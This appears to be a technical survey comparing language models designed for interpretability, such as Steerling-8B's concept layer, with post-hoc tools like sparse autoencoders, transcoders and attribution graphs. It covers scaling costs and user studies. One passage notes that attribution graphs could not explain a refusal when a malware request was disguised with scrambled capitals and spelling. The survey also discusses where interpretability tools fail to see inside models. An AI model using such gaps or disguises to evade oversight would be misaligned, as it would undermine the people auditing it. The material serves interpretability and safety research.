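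In the only outside measurement, Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the released model on one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". Named concepts made up only 7–18% of the model's internal state at each token, and unknown concepts made up most of the rest. These shares of internal activity don't translate directly into shares of a score, but if scores divide up in a similar way, most of the 0.876 comes from concepts without labels. The names also didn't always fit. The strongest concept for "popular" promoted the words "popular" and "famous", but the strongest one for "Python" promoted programming terms for data types.

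Because the measure ignores signs, it can report a high concept contribution even when the concepts have no net effect on a score. Suppose named concepts add 3 to a score, unknown concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 6 out of 7, or 86%, although the concepts cancel out and the entire net score comes from the residual. Nobody has shown that this happens often in Steerling-8B, but its average concept contribution of 0.876 doesn't rule it out.

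Researchers can name the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looks for a theme in the words that each concept promotes most. Some themes are clear, such as British spelling, broken characters, and words for "you" in six languages. On a coherence score calculated from the model's vectors, most unknown concepts get about 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for named ones. A language model rated the two groups as about equally crisp and useful. Naming them may make much more of the model readable, but as with other post-hoc analysis, a plausible label can miss part of what a concept does.

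Keeping named and unknown concepts separate was also difficult. If both carry the same information, the split between them is partly arbitrary. The team's measure of overlap stayed near zero for most of the main training run and then rose sharply. Further training lowered it to 1.55, but instruction training raised it to 2.86. The instruction-trained version, which is the one people would talk to, is therefore worse on this measure of interpretability, although its concept contribution improved to 0.893.

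### The layers underneath

The exact split applies only after the transformer has run. About 96% of the parameters lie outside the concept layer, and they compute the concept values as opaquely as in any other model. If the model completes "17 × 24 =" with "408", the split might show that a concept for multiplication raised the score of the right token, but it would not show how the model worked out the product or whether it had memorised it.

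Researchers can also estimate which prompt words activated a concept. They gradually change each word from a blank to its actual value and add up the effect on the concept along the way. This can link a prompt word to a concept and the concept to an output token, but it leaves out the intermediate steps. It also treats each word's contribution as separate, though the words' effect may depend on how they combine.

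How much this matters depends on the question. A bank could use the split to check whether a concept for ethnicity directly raised the score of the word "reject", provided that the concept has a name and nothing else carries the same information. Leakage and the unknown concepts make both conditions hard to check. A researcher who wants to know whether the model planned a deception would need to look at the layers below, where Steerling-8B is little easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer.

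Almost all of this evidence comes from the company that built the model. The model had no independent benchmark results when Morishige tried it in March 2026. Its weights are public, so outsiders could measure the named share across many texts, test the concept values for hidden information, and check whether the explanations still hold on unfamiliar subjects.

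## Does the cost shrink as models grow?

Steerling-8B has no counterpart trained without its concept layer, so its developers infer the layer's effect from smaller models, which they trained both with and without it. They conclude that the layer reduces capability only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. But the reduction can stay constant in nats while the extra compute needed to offset it grows, or the reverse, so the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

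### Three ways a cost can scale

Suppose an ordinary model's loss follows

$$L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-0.15},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $L_\infty$ is the floor. The second term is the *reducible* loss, the part that more compute can remove. (The exponent is larger than the 0.060 used earlier because it describes only this part of the loss.)

Now suppose a constrained model is always 0.02 nats worse. To express the gap in compute, ask how much less compute an ordinary model would need to do equally badly. If the ordinary model's reducible loss is $R$, the ratio is

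$$\left(\frac{R+0.02}{R}\right)^{1/0.15}.$$

This is 1.14 when $R$ is 1.0 nat and 1.89 when $R$ is 0.2. The gap in nats is the same, but gaining another 0.02 nats takes far more compute near the floor.

The table compares this with two other forms of cost. All three start with the same gap. The ordinary model's compute grows about 46,000-fold as its reducible loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

| Form of the cost | Loss gap in nats | Compute ratio |
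|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss gap | 0.020 → 0.020 | 1.14 → 1.89 |
| Fixed compute multiplier | 0.020 → 0.004 | 1.14 → 1.14 |
| Changed exponent (0.14 instead of 0.15) | 0.020 → 0.027 | 1.14 → 2.33 |

For a developer of very large models, a fixed or falling multiplier is therefore better than a permanent loss gap. With a permanent gap of 0.02 nats, the constrained model's lowest achievable loss is 0.02 nats higher than the ordinary model's. Once the ordinary model is within 0.02 nats of its own lowest achievable loss, the constrained model can't match it with any amount of compute.

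*Q-Sparse* (2024) gives an example of a cost that shrinks in nats. It studies language models with sparse activations, with the aim of making them efficient to run. The fitted law for a model with $N$ parameters and a share $S$ of its activations set to zero is

$$L(N,S) = E + \frac{A(S)}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

Sparsity changes the coefficient $A(S)$ but not the loss floor $E$ or the exponent $\alpha$. At a given sparsity, a sparse model therefore needs a fixed multiple of a dense model's parameters to match its loss, and the loss gap between sparse and dense models of equal size shrinks as both grow.

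Removing superposition could be worse, because it might change the exponent of the scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a toy model in two regimes. With weak superposition, a model of width $m$ represents only about the $m$ most frequent features, and its loss depends on the total frequency of the rest. If the feature of rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$, that total falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature with some interference, and the loss falls as $1/m$ for many different frequency distributions. In this example, making the model 100 times wider would cut the loss tenfold with weak superposition and a hundredfold with strong superposition.

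In tests, four families of open language models showed strong superposition and matched the toy model's predictions. If the toy model is right, a design that gave every feature its own dimension would fall further behind models that use superposition with each increase in width. The argument doesn't cover designs that only reduce superposition, or that add enough units to make up for losing it.

### The Guide Labs sweep

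Madsen and colleagues ran the only controlled scaling study of a language model that is interpretable by design. They trained four families of models: autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving larger models fewer tokens to keep total compute about the same. They fitted a curve to the results to find the lowest loss at each budget, then fitted a power law to each family's four minima. The compute totals include the concept layer's overhead.

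They list compute budgets from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the ordinary models, a factor of 17, and from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ for the concept models, a factor of 31. Both ranges are much narrower than the three orders of magnitude they say the sweep covers, and the two overlap over only a factor of ten.

| Family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Fitted floor in nats (90% interval) |
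|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Within each pair of models, the concept model improves faster with compute than the ordinary one, and their exponents differ by more than the intervals allow. The exponents therefore don't support the equal slopes described in a summary on the company's website, where Madsen and colleagues write that the interpretable models follow the ordinary ones with "the same slope and a small constant gap". The technical report instead describes a small fixed shift in the exponents, but such a shift would make the gap change as compute grows. If these slopes continued, a concept model that started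 5% behind would catch up after a 130-fold increase in compute for autoregressive models, or a 13-fold increase for diffusion models, and then pull ahead.

That is unlikely to happen. The lower floors are also implausible, since they imply that adding a concept layer makes text itself about 0.7 nats more predictable. Four budgets so closely spaced probably cannot determine a floor.

### Why the concept models seem to improve faster

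Madsen and colleagues suspect that the steeper slopes come from the smallest models. Every concept model carries the same full library of named and unknown concepts, however small the transformer underneath. Their formula for compute shows how heavy this is for each token:

| Transformer parameters | Extra compute from the concept layer |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 191% |
| 85 million | 52% |
| 400 million | 19% |
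| 1.5 billion | 10% |
| 5 billion | 4% |
| 8 billion | 3% |

This overhead shrinks as models grow, which makes them appear to learn faster, but the shrinkage explains only part of the difference. By the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the best model sizes for these budgets would be roughly 300 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Over that range, the overhead falls from about 25% to 10%, which would steepen the autoregressive exponent by about 0.002, out of a difference of 0.010. Small models may also have trouble learning so many concepts from so little text, or may have to give up capacity they need for predicting words.

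The overhead shrinks as models grow because the concept library stays the same size, but Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the library to millions of concepts. At 8 billion parameters, handling a million named concepts the current way would nearly double the compute per token. The compression they already use for the unknown concepts would reduce that increase to about 3%, but they haven't tested it on named ones.

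Two features of the set-up add to the uncertainty. Models of every size and family used the same peak learning rate, and a badly chosen learning rate can waste half the compute. For diffusion models, the exponent also depends on the loss estimator. Four estimators applied to the same ordinary diffusion models gave exponents from −0.039 to −0.071, a wider spread than the gap between the models with and without concepts. The comparison within each pair is still fair because it uses a single estimator, but a different estimator might give a different gap.

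### What the 8-billion-parameter model adds

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the sweep. Madsen and colleagues predicted its loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the small diffusion models with concepts. They predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. A power law without a floor predicted about 2.25, so including the floor made the prediction much more accurate.

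An error of 0.11 nats is small for such a long extrapolation, but it corresponds to a substantial difference in compute. With the fitted floor of 1.94 and an exponent of 0.15, we would expect a loss of 2.72 from a model with about 2.8 times less compute. The shortfall may have nothing to do with concepts, since the large model had a different data mixture and the masking problems described earlier.

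The prediction also tests only whether concept models scale predictably. It provides little evidence of how much the concepts raise the loss, because that depends on how well an otherwise identical ordinary model would have done. The fitted loss floor for ordinary diffusion models is 2.66 nats. If that were exact, an ordinary model could have beaten Steerling-8B by at most 0.06 nats. If the floor were 1.95, the bottom of its interval, the difference could have been as large as 0.77. The sweep is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a very large increase in loss at 8 billion parameters.

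### Do the concepts get better with scale?

All four of the team's interpretability measures improved with compute in both concept families. The team first fitted each measure against compute alone, which explained 50–75% of the variation between models. Fitting against parameters and training tokens as two separate variables explained 62–94%. The next table compares the predictions for Steerling-8B with the results.

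| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their names, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

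The overlap was lower than the first fit predicted, which Madsen and colleagues highlight, but it was two and a half times what the second fit predicted, and the second fit describes the small models much better. After instruction training, the overlap was higher than both predictions. It is also sensitive to the training schedule. In the small diffusion models, it fell three- to tenfold in the last phase of training, when several settings changed together.

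Even an uninformative model could have a low detection error, because almost all of the 33,732 named concepts are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten of them, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.003.

Larger models detected concepts better and kept named and unknown concepts further apart, while more training text improved how well concepts matched their names. No single way of dividing a compute budget between model size and training text is therefore best for all of these measures. The measures describe only the concept layer, so better scores don't mean that the transformer underneath has become easier to follow.

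### Other designs at several sizes

Evidence on other designs is more limited and mixed. Softmax linear units without the extra normalisation step lost more capability in larger models, and so did Monet. Wider Lipschitz-bounded networks certified more ImageNet images, but on small datasets Hu and colleagues found that enlarging the networks further raised natural accuracy and lowered certified accuracy. Without a matching series of ordinary networks for comparison, we can't tell whether the gap is closing.

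Making weight-sparse models wider improves their capability and shrinks their circuits, but only by adding zero weights that dense hardware still has to process. Gao and colleagues think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

The trend is more favourable if we count only nonzero weights. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted a scaling law for weight sparsity in image and language models. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, the best level of sparsity rose with the amount of training data. They also studied patterns that suit existing hardware, in which a fixed number of weights in each small group are nonzero, typically two in every four. The sparsest readable models keep far fewer, at one in a thousand.

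*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports that the largest perturbation a model can provably withstand grows roughly with the square root of its capacity. The fitted exponent was 0.453 over capacities from 4 to 1,024, so doubling the size of that perturbation takes between four and five times the capacity. The main tests used synthetic linear regression problems, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers or chatbots.

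The evidence is better for robustness that isn't formally proven. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training of text classifiers built from the Pythia language models. The compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training. It also needs about ten times as much for pretraining, because the Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens. Adversarial training compute therefore falls by about 60% relative to pretraining compute.

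Canale also proves that if a burden is the sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, and a fit to small models underestimates the final exponent. For example, with size measured in units of the smallest model, a burden of $0.9\,N^{0.5} + 0.1\,N^{1.2}$ grows like $N^{0.57}$ at the smallest size and like $N^{1.15}$ at a thousand times that size. The Guide Labs sweep has a similar weakness. The burden measured in its small models comes mostly from the library and fades with size, which could hide a second burden that grows slowly.

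### Are large ordinary models harder to analyse?

The value of a readable design also depends on how hard the ordinary model is to analyse. Many researchers expect larger models to be harder. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, gives three reasons to expect this above 70 billion parameters: there are too many combinations of components to inspect by hand, each output may depend on more heads in more layers, and superposition may be more severe, though the survey presents this last point as a hypothesis.

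Direct measurements are more mixed. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could interpret nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger datasets improved interpretability, and none of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. The paper also didn't report that models had become steadily harder to interpret.

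Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied individual units in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They ran two independently trained models on the same inputs and picked out pairs of units, one from each model, that were each other's closest match in activity. They call these *Rosetta neurons*. A unit that recurs in separate models probably reflects something in the data, because an arbitrary mixture of features is unlikely to appear twice.

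The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units. With an exponent of 0.6, that fiftyfold increase brings about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all units falls to about a fifth of what it was. Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, each one increasingly promoted a small set of words. In vision models, GPT-5.4 classified units based on the images that activated them most. The share classified as having a single meaning rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among other units.

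Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. A network gives its most useful features their own units and leaves the rest in superposition. As it grows, it can isolate more features, but it also represents many new ones, most of which remain in superposition. The isolated features in larger models are more specialised, with more units for code and mathematics. One unit in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model identified JavaScript almost perfectly in a collection of code in several languages. Training another model on the code this unit selected worked practically as well as training on correctly labelled JavaScript.

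A larger ordinary model may therefore be a better place to search for a particular concept. But as models grow, anyone trying to account for the whole network faces a growing majority of units that don't have a single meaning. Both conclusions rest on rough proxies and leave out whatever a model represents in directions spread over many units.

Circuits also don't vary with model size in any simple way. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to cut a model's performance on a task by 80%. Each head in the Pythia models has its own keys and values, while groups of heads share them in the Qwen2.5 models. Many current models use this shared design, called grouped-query attention, to save memory.

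| Model | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts known at all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any trend with size. Venkatesh attributes this difference to grouped-query attention, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and recipe. If that explanation is right, developers adopted a design for efficiency that also concentrates circuits, without giving up anything extra.

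Concentration may not make a model easier to understand. In the two larger Qwen models, choosing names and recalling facts both depended most on a head in the first layer. Removing a head that early could damage everything the model does, and the count of one would then reflect a general weak point rather than a small circuit. Removing a shared set of keys and values also disables every head in its group, which is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Venkatesh checked that removing other heads did little harm, but testing how much the critical head matters for unrelated text would be more informative.

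## When does designing for analysis beat analysing afterwards?

Developers can also build the most capable model they can and try to explain it afterwards, so that its users lose no capability. But the tools for this take a lot of compute to train and miss much of what a model does, and each new question requires more analysis. Designing for analysis is better when these drawbacks outweigh the loss of capability, or when post-hoc analysis can't answer the question at all.

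### Turning activity into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activity at one point in a trained network as a short list of features. Let $x$ be the vector of numbers that the network computes for one token at some layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version that scores every feature in a large dictionary and keeps only the $k$ highest scores:

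$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the dictionary vector of one feature. The autoencoder sums the vectors of the chosen features, weighted by their scores, and training makes the result $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. After training, people or language models read the passages that activate a feature and guess what it means.

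Leo Gao's team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. To see how much the features miss, they ran GPT-4 with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at that one layer. Its loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting $x$ to zero. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on that measure, but zeroing $x$ does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

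Only the copy of the model used for analysis gets worse, and users keep the original. But the features leave out whatever separates GPT-4 from a model with a tenth of its training compute, and that may include the abilities people most want to understand. The problem also grows with model size. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed $k$, larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

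Some features are also hard to describe. For one feature, a simple word pattern had 97% precision but caught only 56% of the cases in which the feature was active. For another, those figures were 6% and 5%.

### Following a computation

An SAE describes the activity at one point, but not how the next block of neurons uses it. A transcoder imitates the block itself, taking the same input $x$ and trying to produce the same output:

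$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

It has many more units than the original block, and a penalty during training keeps most of them inactive. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed why this helps with tracing. If no attention head comes between them, an early feature $i$ contributes

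$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to a later feature $j$, where $z_i$ is the early feature's activity, $d_i$ is the vector it writes and $e_j$ is the vector the later feature reads. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. With SAEs, the connection runs through the original neurons and changes from one input to the next.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as SAE features. In a blind check of 50 of each, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to show that either type is more readable. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters.

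*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The team then draws an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another. To make these contributions add up exactly, the team holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values on that prompt.

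An 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing their first letter, and those features raise the score of "DAG". Most graphs take longer to read because, even after pruning, they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and researchers group similar features by hand.

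The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of about 22%. In the smaller 18-layer model, replacing every block of neurons with transcoder features left the most likely next token unchanged in about half of the tests. Those tests excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily, so the predictions should agree more often on ordinary text.

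Ameisen and colleagues describe several things the graphs don't explain:

- **Attention.** After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model looked there. The team found many cases in which this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".
- **Unusual inputs.** When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The graph therefore couldn't show how the model came to refuse.
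- **Whether the mechanism is the same.** The team changed a feature's activity in both the original model and its replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

The second gap is especially awkward for safety work, because people trying to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

### Results on practical tasks

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it helps someone detect or change a behaviour, but the results so far are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues used SAEs and three other post-hoc methods to change what models write, and found that performance varied widely across models and features. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. The team then gave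 SAE research a lower priority.

A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects. The DeepMind result is therefore evidence against using SAEs to find something already known, but weaker evidence about using them to discover something nobody thought to label. Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is harder still. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes that problem as "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

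### Sparse circuits from a finished model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse structure in an ordinary model's own weights, without training a second network to imitate it. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$, in which both $A$ and $B$ contain many zeros. For an input $h$, the output becomes

$$hW \approx \sum_i (h \cdot a_i)\, b_i,$$

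where $a_i$ is a column of $A$ and $b_i$ is a row of $B$. Each term is a unit that reads some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs, and researchers can switch it off separately. The method fixes the number of nonzero entries and looks for the $A$ and $B$ that best preserve the matrix's output on a small sample of text. Finding the best pair is NP-hard, so it improves one matrix at a time while holding the other fixed.

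For a single matrix in GPT-2, a few thousand tokens brought the loss close to the original model's, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. The circuits for four test tasks also had fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features. Exact factorisations without zeros needed more connections, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not merely from splitting the matrix in two.

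Errors accumulate when the method replaces every attention and neuron matrix in GPT-2. Yan and colleagues reduced these errors by training the nonzero entries further, and compared the resulting model with one trained from scratch with sparse weights.

| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition and further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
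| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The adjusted model matched the one trained from scratch using less than 1% as many tokens. This count excludes GPT-2's original training text, which is fair for someone who already has a trained model and wants to analyse it. On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hurt its performance little or not at all, so those circuits had missed what the model relied on.

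But this sparsity is much milder than in the weight-sparse models described earlier. About 68% of the weights are zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest of those models. Yan and colleagues count 9,208 units in one type of matrix across 12 layers, or about 767 per matrix. If the other matrices have similar numbers, each unit in the full replacement has roughly 700 connections on average, which is too many to draw the circuit by hand.

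The units don't necessarily have single meanings either, and a different text sample or sparsity level could produce different units. The largest model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, had only one matrix replaced. The decomposition greatly reduces the compute needed to look for circuits in an ordinary model, but it hasn't yet produced anything like the nine-connection circuit for closing a string.

### Who pays, and when

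A designed model takes extra compute to train, which the developer pays for once, and may take extra compute to run, which someone pays for on every use. Post-hoc analysis requires tools for each model and an analyst's time for each question. If both routes give equally good answers, design is cheaper once the number of questions exceeds

$$\frac{\text{extra training} + \text{extra running} - \text{post-hoc tools}}{\text{analyst's saving per question}}.$$

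The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, a readable model needs 30% more training compute to match an ordinary one and 5% more compute to run. Having an analyst answer a question costs \$20,000 with the ordinary model and \$4,000 with the readable one.

| | Lending model | Mid-sized language model | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | \$10,000 | \$10 million | \$1 billion |
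| Ordinary running, over the model's life | \$10,000 | \$40 million | \$4 billion |
| Extra training and running | \$3,500 | \$5 million | \$500 million |
| Post-hoc tools | \$0 | \$1 million | \$20 million |
| Questions needed to break even | 1 | 250 | 30,000 |

The percentages are the same in all three columns, but the extra compute grows with the model while the saving on each question does not. A small model therefore saves compute overall from the first question, while a frontier model may never do so. The result also depends heavily on the compute multiplier. If the mid-sized model needed 100 times the compute for both training and running, the most favourable estimate for weight-sparse models, it would take about 309,000 questions to recover the extra compute.

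Different people also pay for the two routes. The developer pays to train a readable model, and users bear the burden of running it through higher prices or slower answers. If the developer trains an ordinary model instead, an auditor, regulator or academic may have to analyse it. A developer that counts only its own spending could therefore choose the ordinary model even if the readable one would be cheaper overall.

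Analysts have less work to do when they share tools. Ameisen and colleagues note that the large initial effort of training a transcoder is spread over every later use. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since worked together on replicating and extending attribution graphs.

### What the advocates of each route argue

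In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Rudin proposes that high-stakes decisions based on tables of data should use an opaque model only if no equally accurate interpretable one can be built. Rudin would allow exceptions where the model is always right or people can easily check its answers. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model. This is a good reply to the objection that transparent models are sometimes worse, because a developer can show when that is true for a particular task.

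Rudin accepts that language generation benefits from very complex models, so the rule doesn't settle whether to design chatbots for analysis or analyse them afterwards. Guide Labs argues for designing chatbots for analysis too. Its best argument is that the concept layer adds little computation to a large model, and that the concepts are known before anyone asks a question. Critics can answer that the layers beneath it still need post-hoc analysis.

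When Gao and colleagues announced their weight-sparse transformers, they described the fully readable model they hope to build as a way to learn how such systems work. That purpose answers the complaint about running costs, because a model built for study has few users and the research group pays to train it only once.

The plan depends on whether the lessons carry over. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the announcement, pointed out that the circuits behind a model's goals and principles would presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels. Sheng and Fu also found that existing attempts to match circuits between sparse and dense models are inconclusive. Still, a fully understood model would give post-hoc researchers a known right answer to check their tools against, which they currently lack.

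Other researchers prefer to work directly on the most capable models with whatever tools help. They can answer the criticism that their explanations are incomplete by arguing that a tool only has to improve on the alternative, and that studying a weaker model may reveal nothing about abilities it lacks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Researchers studied its strategies and found new concepts that could be taught to grandmasters. A readable program that played worse might never have learned them. This argument is strongest for discovery and for catching some problems early, and much weaker when someone needs assurance that a problem is absent.

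### Do readable models help the people who use them?

The break-even calculation assumes that people can make use of a readable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's formula, which had either two features or eight.

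People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-feature model, and their own estimates were no more accurate.

To see whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds \$350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price *less* than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in an experiment where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and essentially disappeared when a message warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

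Yet the researchers could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they chose the apartment to exploit this weakness. Transparency helped experts who examined the model in advance, but was unhelpful or harmful to laypeople who used it one case at a time. Professionals who have to approve hundreds of predictions a day may be in the same position as the laypeople, though the experiments didn't test that.

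People nevertheless say they want explanations. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a study of image classifiers, said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the explanations lower after seeing their test results, so some of that preference may rest on overconfidence.

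In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, Kenny and Shah (2024) made a language model classify text through human-defined concepts, as a regulator might require. Accuracy fell from 68.68% to 60.75% in one comparison and from 84.16% to 77.41% in another, an average drop of 7.34 percentage points. It didn't fall when the model could form its own concepts without human labels. The loss therefore came from making the concepts match people's categories, which is also what makes them useful to a regulator.

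Kenny and Shah then ran a pilot with eight insurance adjusters. The adjusters worked faster and had more appropriate confidence in their decisions with the constrained model's help than without AI. But eight people are too few for a firm result, and the pilot didn't test whether a more accurate opaque model would have helped them more.

### A controller that must stay stable

Consider a small neural network that keeps a pendulum upright. Engineers want to know that it will return to the upright position from any starting state in some region. They can prove this with a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which acts like a measure of remaining energy. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the target state is 0, the requirements are

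$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) \ \text{ for } x_t \ne 0.$$

The last condition has to hold throughout a region $V(x) \le c$. A state that starts in that region then never leaves it, and it approaches the target if $V$ and the system are continuous and the region is bounded.

Ordinary training can miss this by a tiny amount. Take a simplified system with one number as its state, $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u$, where $u$ is the controller's output. Suppose a trained network computes $u = -0.7\,x_t + 0.01$, which gives

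$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.01.$$

The system settles at 0.02 instead of 0. This is close enough for many purposes, but it means that no verifier can prove that the state approaches 0. If the engineers subtract the network's output at zero from all of its outputs, $u$ becomes $-0.7\,x_t$ and the next state is exactly half the present one. The function $V(x) = x^2$ then falls to a quarter of its value at every step, so the proof takes one line. The change also improves the controller, because the system now converges to 0 instead of 0.02.

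For harder systems, Yang, Dai and colleagues showed in 2024 how to train a controller and its Lyapunov function together. Training searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and corrects the networks. A branch-and-bound verifier then checks the whole region.

This is far easier than certifying an image classifier. A pendulum's state has two numbers, its angle and its speed, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. One proof also covers every state in the region, so each input doesn't need its own. Design is clearly better here, because the extra training takes little compute for such a small network, and a normally trained network might not have the property. The guarantee does depend on the equations for the pendulum being right, and a worn motor or a gust of wind could break it unless the proof allows for such disturbances.

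### A model that decides on loans

Lending data are tabular, and interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on tabular data. Rudin reports that newer methods have produced models for the FICO credit data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning.

A lender also faces many more questions than the break-even table suggests, because American law requires it to give every rejected applicant specific reasons. The lender can read those reasons from the terms that lowered the score if its model is additive, but an opaque model requires a post-hoc explanation for each applicant, and some of those explanations may give the wrong reason.

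Accuracy could still determine which model is better for a large lender. Suppose the readable model leads to 100 more defaults a year, at \$5,000 each. The \$500,000 loss would cancel the analyst's saving on about 31 questions at the invented rate used above. The lender therefore has reason to measure the accuracy gap on its own data before choosing.

The apartment experiments suggest that developers and auditors should study the readable model's curves before anyone relies on them, looking for the equivalent of the \$350,000 bathroom. Loan officers may do better with a warning about unusual applications than with the full formula on every screen.

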